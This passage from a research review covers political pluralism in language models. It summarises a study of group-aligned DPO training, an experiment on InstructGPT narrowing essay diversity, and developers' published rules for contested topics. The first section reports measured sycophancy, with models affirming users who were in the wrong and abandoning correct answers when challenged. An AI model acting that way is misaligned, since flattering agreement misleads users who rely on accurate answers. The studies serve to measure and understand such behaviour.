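*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) looked for effects of this kind of training beyond the opinions it targets. The study adapted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 American demographic groups, using each of three methods (a one-line description of the group, SFT and DPO), which produced 156 versions. The training data came from Pew surveys. For each question, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another.

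The researchers then tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. They asked the models factual questions with and without including a user's mistaken belief, challenged their answers with "Are you sure?", and had the models respond to 200 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the author to be in the wrong. None of the prompts indicated the user's group.

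DPO changed sycophancy in different directions depending on the party and the measure. Models adapted to Democrats affirmed the Reddit posters more after DPO, and models adapted to Republicans affirmed them less by about the same amount. The Republican decrease appeared in all four models and the Democratic increase in three. The Democratic versions also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged. Because the changes ran in opposite directions, averaging the seven measures hid about half of the movement. By one such average, 9 of the 52 DPO versions would have looked unchanged, although each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

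The benefits were also uneven. Every group's match improved after DPO, but the original models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and that gap roughly doubled. The models initially matched women less well than men, but matched them better after DPO. DPO improved the match more than SFT in 83% of comparisons and changed the models' style less.

The tests may have counted some differences of opinion as sycophancy. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned one group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, whoever is asking. They also trained each version only once, so some differences could be accidents of training. Their results are better evidence that training on a group's views changes behaviour outside the survey than that it makes models sycophantic. The training data also reduced each group to one answer per question, so the study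 can't show what would happen if a model learned a group's full range of opinion.

### Effects on what users write

If people write with a narrow model, their texts may become more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested this in a controlled experiment on argumentative essays. Some participants received suggestions from the base model GPT-3, some from the feedback-tuned InstructGPT, and some wrote without help.

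Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less diverse in wording and content, and different writers' essays resembled each other more. Essays written with GPT-3 showed no significant reduction in diversity. This is unusually direct evidence that the difference between a base and a tuned model can carry over into people's work.

The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts that participants wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the experiment gives no sign that the model narrowed how they wrote on their own, let alone what they believed. But readers see the whole essay, so if many people publish texts that a few models helped write, public debate could become more uniform even if nobody's opinions change. Both models are now very old, and an assistant that drafts an entire essay contributes far more of the text than InstructGPT did.

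### What developers ask of their models

The leading companies' published rules for contested questions mostly combine Overton and steerable pluralism. Under these rules, the model should be balanced by default and take a side when the user asks. The companies do not describe giving answers in proportion to public opinion as an aim for political topics.

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*, an undated page, says Gemini should present several points of view in a balanced way on divisive topics unless the user has requested a specific one. If someone asks for a letter on how lower taxes help communities, Gemini should write it. If users ask for its opinion without giving their own, it should offer a range of views. Google treats settled facts differently. If asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that the claim is false before describing why some people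 believe it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public rulebook that ranks the instructions a model may receive, from the company's own down to the user's. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company says it aims to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. Under the rulebook, models should also generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so a model shouldn't drift toward a user's politics because of hints in the conversation. Mundada and colleagues observed this kind of drift. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, but developers who build on its models can explicitly set a point of view.

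Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics objectively and to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. One trait it lists is that Claude should not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as political advertising or propaganda. This goes further than Google's and OpenAI's rules on persuasion. A strict reading would rule out some one-sided writing that Gemini's rules allow, although much depends on what counts as "unduly".

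A model that followed these rules perfectly would give nearly the same balanced answer every time, so little variation among its replies would indicate success. The rules are harder to apply when the model has to act. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that users leave unspecified while limiting side effects. An instruction to be balanced doesn't help an agent decide, for example, which newspaper to subscribe to.

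Models also fall short of their developers' published aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Google writes that it won't always get things right. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta as wanting Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Llama 4 Maverick, like the other seven models they tested, failed to represent more than half of the viewpoints on the average question.
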